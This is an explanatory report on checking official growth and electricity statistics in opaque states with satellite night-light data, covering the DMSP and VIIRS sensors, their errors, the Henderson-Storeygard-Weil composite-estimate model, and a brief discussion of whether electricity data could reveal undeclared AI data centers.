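# Night-time lights and satellite proxies for checking electricity and output statistics in opaque states

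## Why official output and electricity figures are checked from outside

Investors, foreign ministries and international organisations mostly have to rely on the figures that governments publish for economic output and electricity use. This is usually safe enough where a free press, independent courts and a working legislature act as checks on the statistics. An opaque state lacks those checks, and outsiders cannot audit its figures. Economists who study such states have therefore looked for proxies, which are quantities they can measure in place of those they cannot observe or trust. The best-known proxy is the light that satellites record at night; others are electricity use and rail freight. More recently, researchers who work on international agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in electricity because a large computing project has to draw power even if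 a government keeps it secret.

### What GDP growth measures

Growth here means growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The International Monetary Fund, in *Measuring GDP*, defines GDP as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, such as a quarter or a year. Goods used to make other products are left out, so the flour a baker buys is not counted again on top of the bread. Statisticians can calculate the total by adding up the value that each producer adds, the spending of final buyers, or the incomes that production generates, and in theory all three methods give the same answer.

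If a country's output is worth 7 per cent more than last year but prices rose by 4 per cent, real output grew by only about 2.9 per cent, and real growth is the headline figure. Statisticians correct for price changes using a price index called the deflator. If the deflator rises by 2 per cent instead of 4, the same raw data yield real growth of 4.9 per cent. A statistical office can therefore overstate growth without inventing any production, by understating price rises either deliberately or through poor measurement.

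A national agency normally compiles a country's official statistics. In China this is the National Bureau of Statistics of China, whose *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gave the official account of 2025. Agencies share a rulebook, now in its sixth version as the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, but using common definitions does not mean that the figures have been audited. International databases do not audit them either. The World Bank acknowledges that much of its data comes from the statistical systems of its member countries, and that the quality depends on how well those systems perform. A growth rate in the World Bank's database may well be the same number the government published.

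Governments are tempted to overstate economic growth. Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the university's Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that journalists and legislators keep this temptation in check in democracies, and that autocracies lack the same restraints. He estimates from night lights that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent of the true rate. Statisticians may also have reasons to report what their government wants to hear. The Becker Friedman Institute, a Chicago research centre, says in its summary of Martinez's study that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unwelcome.

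### How electricity is counted

People who distrust growth figures turn to electricity data partly because meters measure electricity directly, whereas GDP can only be estimated.

The units are easy to confuse. Load is the power that a user draws at a given moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, and national statistics usually give it in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is what a load of 1 GW uses in 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so for a load that never switches off:

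1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

Dividing annual electricity use in TWh by 8.76 gives the average load in GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts Seattle's annual use of about 9 million MWh, or 9 TWh, to an average load of 1 GW. All data centers in the United States, AI or otherwise, used 176 TWh in 2023, about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure cited in the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*. That is an average load of about 20 GW.

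An annual total doesn't show when electricity was used. A factory that draws 1 GW day and night and one that draws 2 GW for twelve hours a day both use 8.76 TWh a year. Capacity, the most that a power station can produce, is also measured in gigawatts and can be mistaken for actual output. Stations seldom run at full capacity all year, so multiplying a country's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a figure well above what it generates.

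Between the power station and the user, some electricity disappears. Stations use part of their output to run their own pumps and fans. Lines and transformers turn another part into heat. Theft and faulty meters usually end up under losses too. Consumption is what users receive, and an energy balance ties the entries together:

generation + imports = consumption + losses + exports

Countries differ in where they record power stations' own electricity use in the electricity balance. The balance makes lying harder, because anyone who falsifies an entry on one side has to falsify another to match. But it is still an internal check, and in an opaque state the companies that report generation and those that report sales may answer to the same ministry.

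### How official figures go wrong

Outsiders tend to suspect deliberate falsification first. Governments rarely admit to it, but Liaoning, a province in China's north-eastern rust belt, did. In January 2017 its governor, Chen Qiufa, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had faked fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014. Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) put the overall exaggeration of fiscal revenue at around 20 per cent, with some counties reporting more than double their actual income. Tang, in *Chinese province admits to cooking its books*, gives 23 per cent for some local governments at the peak of the fraud, so the size of the worst cases is uncertain. These percentages are for revenue, but Chen also partly blamed the inflated figures for the province's later failure to meet its GDP targets, since honest officials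 then had to show growth from a falsely high base.

Local officials in Liaoning inflated their figures because their promotions depended on growth. Residents suffered as a result, because Beijing sent less money to a province that looked richer than it was and took more of its tax revenue. The central government was misinformed too, so a national figure can be wrong even if nobody in the capital has lied. Caixin Global also reports that the regional GDP figures for 2015 added up to 72.5 trillion yuan, 7 per cent more than the national bureau's figure of 67.7 trillion for the whole country. Double counting of companies that operate in several provinces could explain part of such a gap. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Liaoning's party chief and later premier, said that he preferred data on electricity, rail cargo and bank lending to the local statisticians' figures.

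Nigeria's statisticians made a larger, apparently honest mistake. Until 2014 they calculated GDP from a base year of 1990, weighting the economy by that year's prices and mix of industries. When they moved the base to 2010, GDP rose by 89 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Rebasing Nigeria's GDP* (2025). They revised the figures again in 2025. Semafor's *Nigeria's GDP grows after recalculation* (2025) reports that the economy was 30 per cent larger than previously estimated, at $243 billion for 2024 against the World Bank's $187.8 billion. The activities Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics lists in connection with the new estimates include pension fund administration, modular refineries and households' employment of domestic workers.

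If statisticians miss the same share of the economy every year, their GDP figure is too low but its growth rate is still correct. But if Nigeria's 89 per cent gap had opened evenly over the twenty years between the two base years, the old series would have understated growth by about 3 percentage points a year, whereas a government trying to exaggerate its success would overstate it.

Some governments do not publish at all. North Korea has released no regular national accounts since the 1960s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The growth rate that newspapers print is an estimate that South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, has made every year since 1991 from intelligence and trade data. CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026) reported the latest estimate, growth of 3.5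 per cent. Some specialists think the bank's estimates are too optimistic, but there is no official series to compare them with. A state can also withhold data selectively. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data points that researchers and investors once used.

### What an outside proxy adds

A second number helps only if it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. A little algebra makes this plain. Call the true growth rate *g*. The government reports *g* + *o*, where *o* is the measurement error in the official figure, whether anyone put it there on purpose or not. An economist with a proxy arrives at *g* + *p*, where *p* is the proxy's own error. Subtracting the second from the first removes the truth, which nobody knows:

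(*g* + *o*) − (*g* + *p*) = *o* − *p*

The gap between an official figure and a satellite-based estimate equals the exaggeration in the official figure minus the error in the estimate. If that error is random and unrelated to the exaggeration, it mostly averages out over many countries and years. If the error is biased in the same direction everywhere, perhaps because of a fault in the instrument, economists can correct for it by comparison with countries whose figures are trustworthy. If the error rises with the exaggeration, neither remedy works, and the gap can stay small even when the exaggeration is large.

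A hypothetical country's economy grows by 4 per cent, but its government reports 6. An estimate of 4.5 per cent from night lights would reveal the exaggeration, although the gap would be 1.5 points rather than the true 2. If the government had also inflated its electricity total enough to imply 6 per cent growth, a check against that total would show no gap, and the false figure would appear to be correct.

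Satellites are useful for checking official figures because the government under suspicion does not record the data. The Becker Friedman Institute describes night lights as "largely immune to manipulation". Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating the GDP components that third parties can validate, such as international trade, and instead exaggerate public investment and government consumption. Trade figures can be checked against trading partners' customs records, but nobody abroad keeps a similar record of a government's domestic spending.

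Estimates made abroad may still rely on official data. China reported growth of 5 per cent for 2024. Fortune (2025) noted that some estimates, such as those of Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, matched this figure, while the Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, calculated 2.8 per cent. The banks' agreement supports the official figure only to the extent that they used data that the Chinese authorities had not supplied.

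An independent proxy can still be inaccurate. Suppose that an estimate from lights typically misses the true growth rate by 3 percentage points. A 2-point gap between the official figure and the estimate for one country in one year is then weak evidence of a problem. Averaging over 100 unrelated cases reduces the typical error to 0.3 points, so a persistent 2-point gap becomes hard to dismiss. Even then, the gap is not evidence of a motive. An undercount like Nigeria's and a fraud like Liaoning's could both produce a gap, though with opposite signs.

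### AI data centers as electrical loads

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. It needs a great deal of electricity in a small space. According to Epoch AI, one industry-standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data center.

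The demand is also steady. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes it as high and continuous, with little variation between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some hours than at others. It estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, draw about 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, 30 per cent more per chip. Both works cite a data sheet for the same Nvidia machine, so the lower figure is probably just rounded more coarsely. Over a year of constant running, the two loads would use 0.09 TWh and 1.1 TWh respectively.

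Steady operation narrows the search but does not identify a site by itself, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

A rival might want to find such a load for at least two reasons. Under an agreement that limits AI development, inspectors could watch the chips that a country declares, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would first fail at finding undeclared ones. Without an agreement, an intelligence service would still want to know how far a competitor had got. Electricity use is an obvious thing to check because the chips cannot run without power. The direct method is to search a utility's records for customers with the right pattern of use, but this requires the utility's cooperation,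 which a rival state has good reason to refuse.

Anyone can use published national statistics without permission, but an annual total for a province or an industry is too coarse to reveal a hidden project's flat daily load. The government that would be hiding the project also compiles the figures. If the project generates its own power on site, its consumption may never appear in the grid's accounts.

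How well can outsiders detect false growth figures from data on lights, electricity and freight? Could comparing a state's reports with outside measurements also reveal power demand from an AI project that no declared use explains? The second task is harder in one respect, because an economist studying exaggerated growth can reduce random errors by pooling data from many countries and years, but a hidden data center is a single load in one country. It will stand out only if it is larger than the errors in that country's electricity figures.

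## How satellites measure light at night

A satellite passing over a city at night records only the lamplight that travels upwards, much of it after bouncing off roads and walls. Air scatters some of that light on the way, cloud blocks or blurs it, and the moon adds more light. A sensor converts the light into an electrical signal, which the satellite stores as a number for each patch of ground. Analysts discard the spoiled nights and average the rest into a monthly or annual image. Economists use the term "night lights" for the values in such an image, summed or averaged over a country or district.

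Errors can enter at every step, and their size depends a good deal on the instrument. Most economic studies have used DMSP, the older US military weather satellites, whose annual night-light images start in 1992. VIIRS, a sharper and calibrated sensor, has recorded night lights since 2012.

### DMSP: a cloud sensor that also detects cities

The US Air Force built DMSP to show its pilots where the clouds were. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2020), in *Night Lights in Economics*, trace many of the faults in the data to that purpose. At night the sensor amplifies visible light about a million times to show moonlit clouds, so it also picks up street lamps, fires and gas flares. The amplification, or gain, rises as the moon wanes and falls towards full moon. The data do not include the gain setting because weather forecasters had no use for it. The same street can therefore produce a higher number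 on one night than on another, even though its lamps have not changed.

Averaging over a year would largely correct this if every place had the same mix of nights, but clouds make the mix vary. In the 2007 image of Africa, some pixels are averages of 80 usable nights and others of only four, with particularly few in equatorial West Africa.

The satellites also had very little memory. They first measure brightness from 0 to 255 in fine pixels 560 metres across, then shrink the data before sending them down:

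brightness number = average of a 5 × 5 block of fine pixels ÷ 4, with a ceiling of 63

The result is the scale from 0 to 63 that economists know. Pixels saturate at 63, so further brightening in a city centre that has reached this value is not recorded, and a busy downtown can look no brighter than its suburbs. Gibson and his co-authors cite a statistical reconstruction by Bluhm and Krause in which the brightest 4 per cent of pixels give off about a third of the world's light, almost double their share in the capped data.

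DMSP also puts light in the wrong place. The sensor gathers light from an oval patch of ground and assigns all of it to a smaller pixel in the middle, and the oval widens as the scanner swings to the side. The 5 × 5 averaging spreads the light further. Tuttle and colleagues tested the effect by setting up lamps in dark wilderness. Their single point of light appeared in four to ten pixels, and the satellites misplaced it by 2.9 km on average. In 2013 the lit area of Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, looked 150 per cent larger in DMSP images than in VIIRS images, and the lit area of a small mining town looked about nine times as large. Blurring affects national totals much less, because most of the misplaced light still falls inside the country.

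Satellite images can miss faint light entirely, either because it is too weak for the sensor or because the filters that clear background noise from the annual image remove it too. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite two comparisons of DMSP with VIIRS in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*. Of 600 thinly populated grid cells in Africa that were lit in VIIRS, 72 per cent were dark in DMSP. In North Korea, 77 per cent of the counties that looked entirely dark in DMSP images had some light in VIIRS images. Anyone using DMSP to follow the economy of such a county would have found no light and therefore no growth.

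Finally, different satellites give different readings for the same place. In 2008 the average lit pixel in China measured 10.7 on one satellite and 16.6 on another, which is 55 per cent higher. Sicily is a useful test because its population hardly changed over two decades. DMSP data nevertheless show its light changing by about 6 per cent in a typical year, against 1.7 per cent in VIIRS data. Economists can partly correct for this by estimating a separate constant for each satellite, which removes steady differences between instruments but not changes in a single instrument's gain.

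### VIIRS and the Black Marble product

VIIRS first flew on Suomi NPP, a satellite that NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched in 2011. The table compares VIIRS with DMSP and SDGSAT-1, a Chinese satellite with much finer images, using figures from the two reviews by Gibson and colleagues.

| | DMSP | VIIRS | SDGSAT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-light data from | 1992 | 2012 | 2021 |
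| Local time of overpass | about 7.30 pm; 3.30 am in later data | 1.30 am | about 9 pm |
| Ground covered by one reading, directly below | 25 km² | 0.6 km² | 0.0001 km² |
| Brightness levels stored | 64 | 16,384 | 65,536 |

For measuring growth, calibration matters more than sharpness. VIIRS regularly calibrates its sensor in flight against sunlight scattered by an onboard panel. It reports radiance, the power of the light leaving a patch of ground in a given direction, in physical units (nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian). A reading of 10 should therefore mean the same brightness in 2024 as in 2014. VIIRS can also measure both very dim and very bright places because its brightness range spans almost seven orders of magnitude, compared with fewer than two for DMSP.

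VIIRS passes over at about 1.30 in the morning, when shops have closed and most village lamps are off. But neither the late hour nor the size of the pixels seems to explain why night lights perform poorly in the countryside. In 1,460 rural Chinese counties, Gibson and colleagues compared DMSP, VIIRS and Luojia-01, a Chinese satellite that passes at about 9.30 in the evening and has pixels 130 metres across. The newer instruments predicted farm output, local tax revenue and poverty no better than DMSP did, probably because farming gives off too little light for any of them.

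Two organisations turn the raw VIIRS readings into annual images. The Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines averages the cloud-free nights of each month, then filters out fires, the aurora and other outliers. NASA's product, Black Marble, makes more corrections:

- Moonlight reflected from the ground adds to the reading. DMSP's annual images leave out moonlit nights, whereas Black Marble estimates the moon's contribution and subtracts it, so more nights remain usable.
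- Cloud hides lamps or smears their light. VIIRS has 11 other spectral bands at night that help analysts to find cloudy pixels and drop them, while DMSP has only one.
- Snow reflects lamplight upwards and makes a town look brighter than it does in summer. Black Marble supplies separate values for snow-covered and snow-free nights. An average weighted by the share of each has predicted China's annual economic activity better than the snow-free values alone.

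Black Marble also corrects for the atmosphere, terrain, vegetation and stray light.

Gas flares need separate treatment because they can mask the light from nearby lamps. The Payne Institute's *Eyes on the Arctic* (2025) tracked a Russian gas terminal on the Gydan Peninsula before and after its large flare stack started up. During active flaring, the site was between 1,000 and 100,000 times brighter than its electric lights had been in earlier years. Flares are hot enough to show up in short-wave infrared, so analysts can locate them and exclude the affected pixels from the light total. If they miss a flare in an oil-producing country, the total can jump without a matching rise in lighting or electricity use.

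### Blue light and the change to LED lamps

The night band of VIIRS detects wavelengths of roughly 500 to 900 nanometres, from green light into the near infrared. White LED lamps have a strong blue peak at about 450 nanometres, outside that range. The sodium lamps they often replace emit mostly yellow and orange light and some near infrared, nearly all of it within the range. When a city replaces sodium street lamps with LEDs, VIIRS can therefore record less light even if people on the street see no difference. Many LED fittings also direct more of their light downwards, which lowers the reading further.

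Suppose a country replaces its street lamps over ten years and its recorded light falls by 30 per cent as a result, although its streets look just as bright. The lamp change alone takes about 3.5 per cent a year off the light series, twice the typical yearly movement that VIIRS shows for Sicily. A government that reported growth truthfully would then seem, from the light data, to have exaggerated it.

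Calibration cannot correct the error caused by lamp replacement, because the sensor is working as designed. Economists can remove a change that affects all countries equally in a given year, but countries replace their lamps at different times. If opaque states as a group switched earlier or faster than democracies, the resulting bias would look much like fraud. SDGSAT-1 might help, since it records red, green and blue light separately at 40-metre resolution, but its record is short. A Chinese state academy also runs it, which makes it less useful as an independent check on China.

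### How economists misread the resolution

DMSP data come on a grid of 30 arc-seconds, or squares of about 1 km² at the equator. Analysts copy much coarser readings onto this grid, but many economists have taken its squares to be the area that the sensor measures. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, collected examples of this mistake from economics articles, including the statement that "light intensity is measured at 30 arc second resolution". They also examined the reference lists of 183 economics articles. On average over the period, 42.5 per cent cited nothing from a remote-sensing journal and 30 per cent cited nothing by Christopher Elvidge, who pioneered the data, and both shares were rising.

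The damage goes beyond misplaced light, since the size of the DMSP error depends on how bright a place really is. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson regressed the logarithm of the DMSP number on the logarithm of Black Marble radiance, which serves as the better measure of true brightness:

ln(DMSP) = constant + 0.28 × ln(Black Marble) + noise

With an accurate instrument the slope would be 1. A slope of 0.28 means that a place with twice the radiance has a DMSP number only about 21 per cent higher (2 to the power 0.28 is 1.21). Subtracting true brightness from both sides gives the DMSP error:

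ln(DMSP) − ln(Black Marble) = constant − 0.72 × ln(Black Marble) + noise

The error becomes more negative as true brightness rises, so DMSP understates bright places relative to dim ones. Statisticians call this mean-reverting error, and unlike random error, it does not average out. Black Marble has errors too, which probably lower the estimated slope somewhat, but hardly from 1 to 0.28.

The same study shows that economists' results can depend on which satellite data they use. Places less than 10 metres above sea level are 0.62 log points (about 86 per cent) brighter than others in Black Marble data, but 0.18 log points (about 20 per cent) brighter in DMSP data. The slope of 0.28 accounts for nearly all of the difference, because 0.28 × 0.62 is 0.17.

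When light is the explanatory variable, DMSP data can instead exaggerate its estimated effect. The estimated link between light and children's weight was 1.5 times as strong with DMSP as with VIIRS, because a small change on DMSP's compressed scale represents a large change in actual light. Blurring can also inflate an effect by spreading it over neighbouring places. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, found that the estimated harm to economic activity from expected typhoon damage in Philippine municipalities was over 50 per cent larger with DMSP than with VIIRS. A reader who knows only that a study used DMSP therefore cannot tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

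### Joining the two records

Economists studying growth over several decades need both sensors, because DMSP's original annual images stop in 2013 and VIIRS begins in 2012. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues built a single annual series for 1992 to 2023 in *Illuminating the Global South* (2025), a George Washington University working paper.

Chiovelli and colleagues started from DMSP data that other researchers had already adjusted for differences between satellites, and dealt first with saturation. NOAA offers special DMSP images for a few years, taken on nights when the Air Force turned the gain down so that city centres did not reach the maximum value. Chiovelli and colleagues ranked all pixels with a value of 55 or more by their brightness in the nearest special image, and gave them new values in that order. The new values run from 55 to 2,000 and follow a Pareto distribution, in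 which a few pixels are extremely bright.

Next, they removed the blur. A lit pixel beside a dark one probably gets much of its light from brighter neighbours, so they used these edge pixels to estimate how light spreads with distance. They then subtracted the predicted spillover from every lit pixel, smoothed the result and set negative values to zero. The correction raised the share of dark pixels worldwide in 1992 from 92 to 95 per cent.

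Researchers extended the DMSP series by degrading VIIRS data to match it. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2013, when both sensors covered the full year, to predict each pixel's DMSP value from the VIIRS readings in and around it. They then used the model to produce DMSP-like values for 2014 onwards.

The adjusted series tracks schooling, household wealth and electrification in poor regions better than the unadjusted one, especially over time and for small areas. The improvement is minor across large administrative units, so the adjustment is less useful for studying national GDP. The method also calls for caution because it uses the same shape of Pareto distribution every year, so the values for the brightest pixels partly reflect an assumption about how bright cities are. In a study of almost 300 European regions, Gibson found that a Pareto correction only modestly changed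 measured inequality. The method also does not restore the faint light that DMSP missed.

### Which satellites still operate in late 2026

The DMSP record has ended for most economic purposes. Researchers extended it beyond 2013 with images taken before dawn, but that extension stopped in December 2021. NASA's *Status Update on DMSP Data Products* (2025) gave September 2026 as the planned end of the whole mission.

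VIIRS measurements will continue on different satellites. NOAA's *Cessation of Suomi National Polar-orbiting Partnership (S-NPP) data to users* (2026) gives 1 November 2026 as the last day for data from Suomi NPP, the source of the VIIRS record since 2012; NASA's *Suomi NPP Observations to Cease on November 2, 2026* (2026) puts the end a day later. NOAA has told users to switch to NOAA-21 as the primary source and NOAA-20 as the secondary one. These satellites, launched in 2022 and 2017 respectively, carry their own VIIRS sensors. The two agencies' notices describe the data as comparable or complementary, but not as identical. Analysts will have to use the years when the satellites overlapped to check that the switch does not create a false step in national totals, as satellite changes did with DMSP.

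### Why light is a poor measure of electricity use

In 1997 Elvidge and colleagues compared 21 countries and found that a country's lit area correlated closely with its electricity consumption. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson rank the article as the fifth most cited work on night lights. But comparing whole countries overstates the connection, because a large, rich country has more of everything, including lamps and factories.

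The connection is weaker for smaller areas. In the most sparsely populated districts of Timor-Leste, according to the 2020 review by Gibson and colleagues, 55 per cent of households used electricity as their main light source, yet the satellites recorded almost no light. Among 265 Chinese townships, lights combined with data on land cover and climate explained 43 per cent of the variation in electrification where population was dense and only 12 per cent where it was sparse. Electrification rates count connected households, though, and are a poor guide to how much power anyone uses.

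Land use gives better evidence of how industry affects light readings. In the sample of rural Chinese counties, each additional square kilometre of urban land was associated with 2.5 per cent more light in the county, and each additional square kilometre of industrial and infrastructure land with 1.4 per cent more, holding other built-up land constant. Heavy industry usually uses far more electricity per square kilometre than housing and shops, so ranking the two types of land by light probably reverses their ranking by electricity use.

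Lamps use a fairly small part of an industrial economy's electricity, and outdoor lamps use even less. Motors, heating, cooling and industrial processes use most of the rest. Aluminium smelters and data centers use enormous amounts of electricity indoors, so the only light visible from above at night may be from their outdoor security lamps. Thermal images are a more promising way to look for data centers because their heat has to leave the building.

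Satellites can detect lights that use little power. In a wilderness experiment by Tuttle and his colleagues, DMSP detected eight sodium lamps of 1,000 watts each, 8 kilowatts in all, with metal shields that directed the light skywards. A single cabinet of AI chips draws over twelve times as much power but sends no light into the sky.

The mismatch between electricity use and outdoor light grows with scale. Suppose a country uses 100 TWh of electricity a year, including 2 TWh for outdoor lamps. If the lamps are on for 4,000 hours a year, their combined load is 500 MW. A new server hall drawing a constant 1 GW adds 8.76 TWh, or almost 9 per cent, to national consumption. If the site has 100 kW of outdoor lamps, it adds 0.02 per cent to the country's outdoor lighting. No satellite series could distinguish so small a change in a national total from noise.

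If the same country then fits LED street lamps that need half the power, its electricity use falls by 1 TWh, or 1 per cent, while its recorded light might fall by the 30 per cent assumed earlier. An outsider therefore cannot tell from night lights alone whether a wide gap between the growth of reported electricity use and the growth of light comes from false statistics, a new smelter, a hidden computing project or a switch to LED street lamps.

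## Turning growth in light into an estimate of growth in output

Suppose satellite data show that a country's night-time light grew by 30 per cent in ten years. To compare this with the government's GDP figures, an economist needs to know how much output growth normally accompanies that increase, and how far individual countries depart from the norm. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, developed a way to estimate both, and many later studies use their method or their numbers. They were mainly interested in countries with weak statistical offices, so they treated mistakes in official growth rates as random errors rather than deliberate falsification.

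Such mistakes can be large. Henderson and his co-authors cite a comparison of the 2002 and 2006 editions of the Penn World Table, a standard compilation of national income data. Average growth across countries for 1970 to 1999 was 1.56 per cent a year, and the typical revision to a country's growth rate was 1.1 percentage points. Of the ten African countries with the slowest growth in the 2002 edition, only five were still among the bottom ten in the 2006 edition.

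### The model

The model has three growth rates for each country: reported growth *z*, growth in light *x*, and true growth *y*, which nobody observes. All three are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small.

*z* = *y* + reporting error

*x* = *β* × *y* + light error

Here *β* is the elasticity of light with respect to output. If *β* is 1.2, a country with 10 per cent more output has about 12 per cent more light on average. The light error includes both sensor faults and real differences in how economies grow. Making more steel brightens a country more than writing more software does, even if both add the same amount to GDP. Henderson and his co-authors assume that the two errors are unrelated to each other and to true growth.

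To get from light to output, they turn the relationship round and regress reported growth on light growth. The slope, *ψ*, is the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of light growth (a measure of how much it differs between countries):

predicted growth = *ψ* × *x*, where *ψ* = cov(*x*, *z*) / var(*x*)

It would be natural to expect *ψ* to equal 1/*β*. It is smaller, because part of any change in light is noise and a sensible forecast discounts it:

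*ψ* = (1/*β*) × (share of the variance in light growth that comes from true growth)

In the paper's preferred version, *β* is 1.15, and the variances imply that only about 36 per cent of the variation in light growth comes from true growth. The slope is therefore about 0.3, rather than the 0.87 given by 1/*β*. If a country's light grew 10 per cent more than average, its output is estimated to have grown about 3 per cent more than average.

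Official GDP can be used to estimate *ψ* even though its accuracy is in doubt, provided the reporting errors are random. Random errors are unrelated to light, so they make the estimated slope less precise without biasing it. Exaggeration that varied with true growth would bias it.

Finally, the two sources go into a composite estimate:

composite = *λ* × reported growth + (1 − *λ*) × predicted growth

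The best weight *λ* is the one that makes the expected squared error as small as possible:

*λ* = *V*(light) / (*V*(light) + *V*(reported))

*V*(reported) is the variance of the reporting error and *V*(light) is the variance of the error in the light-based prediction. The larger *V*(reported) is, the less weight the official figures get.

### How well light predicts reported growth

The estimates of *ψ* hardly change with the sample. Henderson and colleagues found 0.277 using annual data for 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. When they compared only 1992–93 with 2005–06, they found 0.320 for 170 countries and 0.327 for 113 low- and middle-income ones.

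In the annual regression by Henderson and his co-authors, light explains about 21 per cent of the variation in GDP within countries once movements common to the whole world are removed. Their main table shows 77 per cent, but most of that comes from terms for each year, which pick up those common movements. They also report the lower figure, and Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, got the same result when they re-ran the data. Over the long period, light explains 28 to 30 per cent of the differences in reported growth.

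Electricity consumption predicted GDP about as well as light did in the 128 countries that had data on both. The authors preferred light because data on it were available almost everywhere, while only 16 of the 30 countries with the worst national accounts had electricity figures.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Calculating *λ* requires four numbers that nobody can observe directly: the variance of true growth, the variances of the two errors, and *β*. The data yield only three equations, or moments:

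var(*z*) = var(*y*) + var(reporting error)

var(*x*) = *β*² × var(*y*) + var(light error)

cov(*x*, *z*) = *β* × var(*y*)

If reported growth differs widely between countries, their true growth rates may differ widely, or their statisticians may be making large mistakes. Both explanations fit the first equation. If the variance of true growth is lower, a higher *β* satisfies the third equation, and the variance of the light error adjusts to satisfy the second. More data of the same kind would therefore not show which explanation is right.

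Henderson and his co-authors therefore used a World Bank rating of countries' statistical capacity, which runs from 0 to 10. They put the 30 countries that scored 3 or less in a bad-data group and the other 83 low- and middle-income countries in a good-data group. They assumed that true growth varies equally in both groups and that light responds to it in the same way. Any extra variation in the bad-data group's reported growth must then come from larger reporting errors.

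That adds an equation but also another unknown, since each group now has its own reporting error. They still needed one more condition, so they assumed that in good-data countries true growth accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in reported growth. The table gives their results for this and other assumed shares.

| Assumed share of true growth, good-data countries | *β* | Weight on reported growth, good data | Weight on reported growth, bad data |
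|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 1.48 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 1.72 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The best-known result comes from the 90 per cent row, where light should get about half the weight (0.52) in countries with bad data and little (0.15) in countries with good data. In the 70 per cent row, light would get two-thirds of the weight in bad-data countries and 0.42 even in good-data ones. The finding that light should get about half the weight in bad-data countries therefore depends partly on a judgement about how accurate the statistics are in good-data countries.

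The variances in the preferred version also show how much accuracy light adds. In a bad-data country, the typical error, spread over the 13 years, is about 1.5 percentage points a year for reported growth and about 1.4 for the light-based prediction. Combining the two reduces it to about 1.0. In a good-data country, combining them reduces the error only from 0.6 points to 0.55, which is hardly worth the effort.

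### A worked example

In this invented example, reported GDP in a sample of countries grew by an average of 4 per cent a year over 13 years, and recorded light grew by an average of 5 per cent a year. One country reports GDP growth of 8 per cent, and its light grew by 7 per cent.

The calculation has to use deviations from the sample mean, because average light growth partly reflects changes of satellite. The constant in the regression for 113 countries is 0.365 over the 13 years, so a country whose recorded light had not changed would still get predicted growth of about 2.8 per cent a year.

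- Reported growth is 8 − 4 = 4 points above the mean.
- Light growth is 7 − 5 = 2 points above the mean.
- The prediction from light is 0.327 × 2 = 0.65 points above the mean, or 4.65 per cent.
- With bad-data weights, the composite is 0.48 × 4 + 0.52 × 0.65 = 2.26 points above the mean, or about 6.3 per cent.
- With good-data weights, it is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 0.65 = 3.50 points above the mean, or 7.5 per cent.

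A country that reports truthfully could easily show a drop from 8 to 6.3 per cent, so the drop does not measure how much the government exaggerated. If growth really was 8 per cent, light should have grown 1.15 × 4 = 4.6 points faster than average, and it fell short of that by 2.6 points. The typical light error in the authors' preferred version works out at about 2.75 points a year over 13 years, which is slightly larger than the shortfall.

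Even if light had grown exactly as fast as true growth of 8 per cent implies, the composite estimate for a country with bad data would be only 6.7 per cent. In a group with poor statistics, an unusually high figure is more likely than not to contain an upward error, so the method pulls it towards the average. This makes sense for someone who wants the best guess for every country, but it would be an unfair test of one government's honesty.

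### Results for real countries

Among the 30 bad-data countries, the largest correction was for Myanmar. Its official figures showed growth of 10.0 per cent a year from 1992–93 to 2005–06, light implied 3.3 per cent, and the composite was 6.5 per cent. Henderson and his co-authors thought the regime quite capable of exaggerating. For Burundi, which went through a civil war in those years, the correction raised growth from −0.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent. For Iran the two estimates were close, at 4.0 per cent from official figures and 3.7 per cent from light.

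For Nigeria, the composite lowered growth from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent a year, but the jump in GDP when statisticians changed the base year in 2014 suggests that the old series had understated growth. The light-based correction may well have gone in the wrong direction. Part of the reason could be that a decline in gas flaring hid growth in ordinary lighting. Areas with flares gave off 31 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's recorded light in 2000, and nearly nine-tenths of that came from Nigeria.

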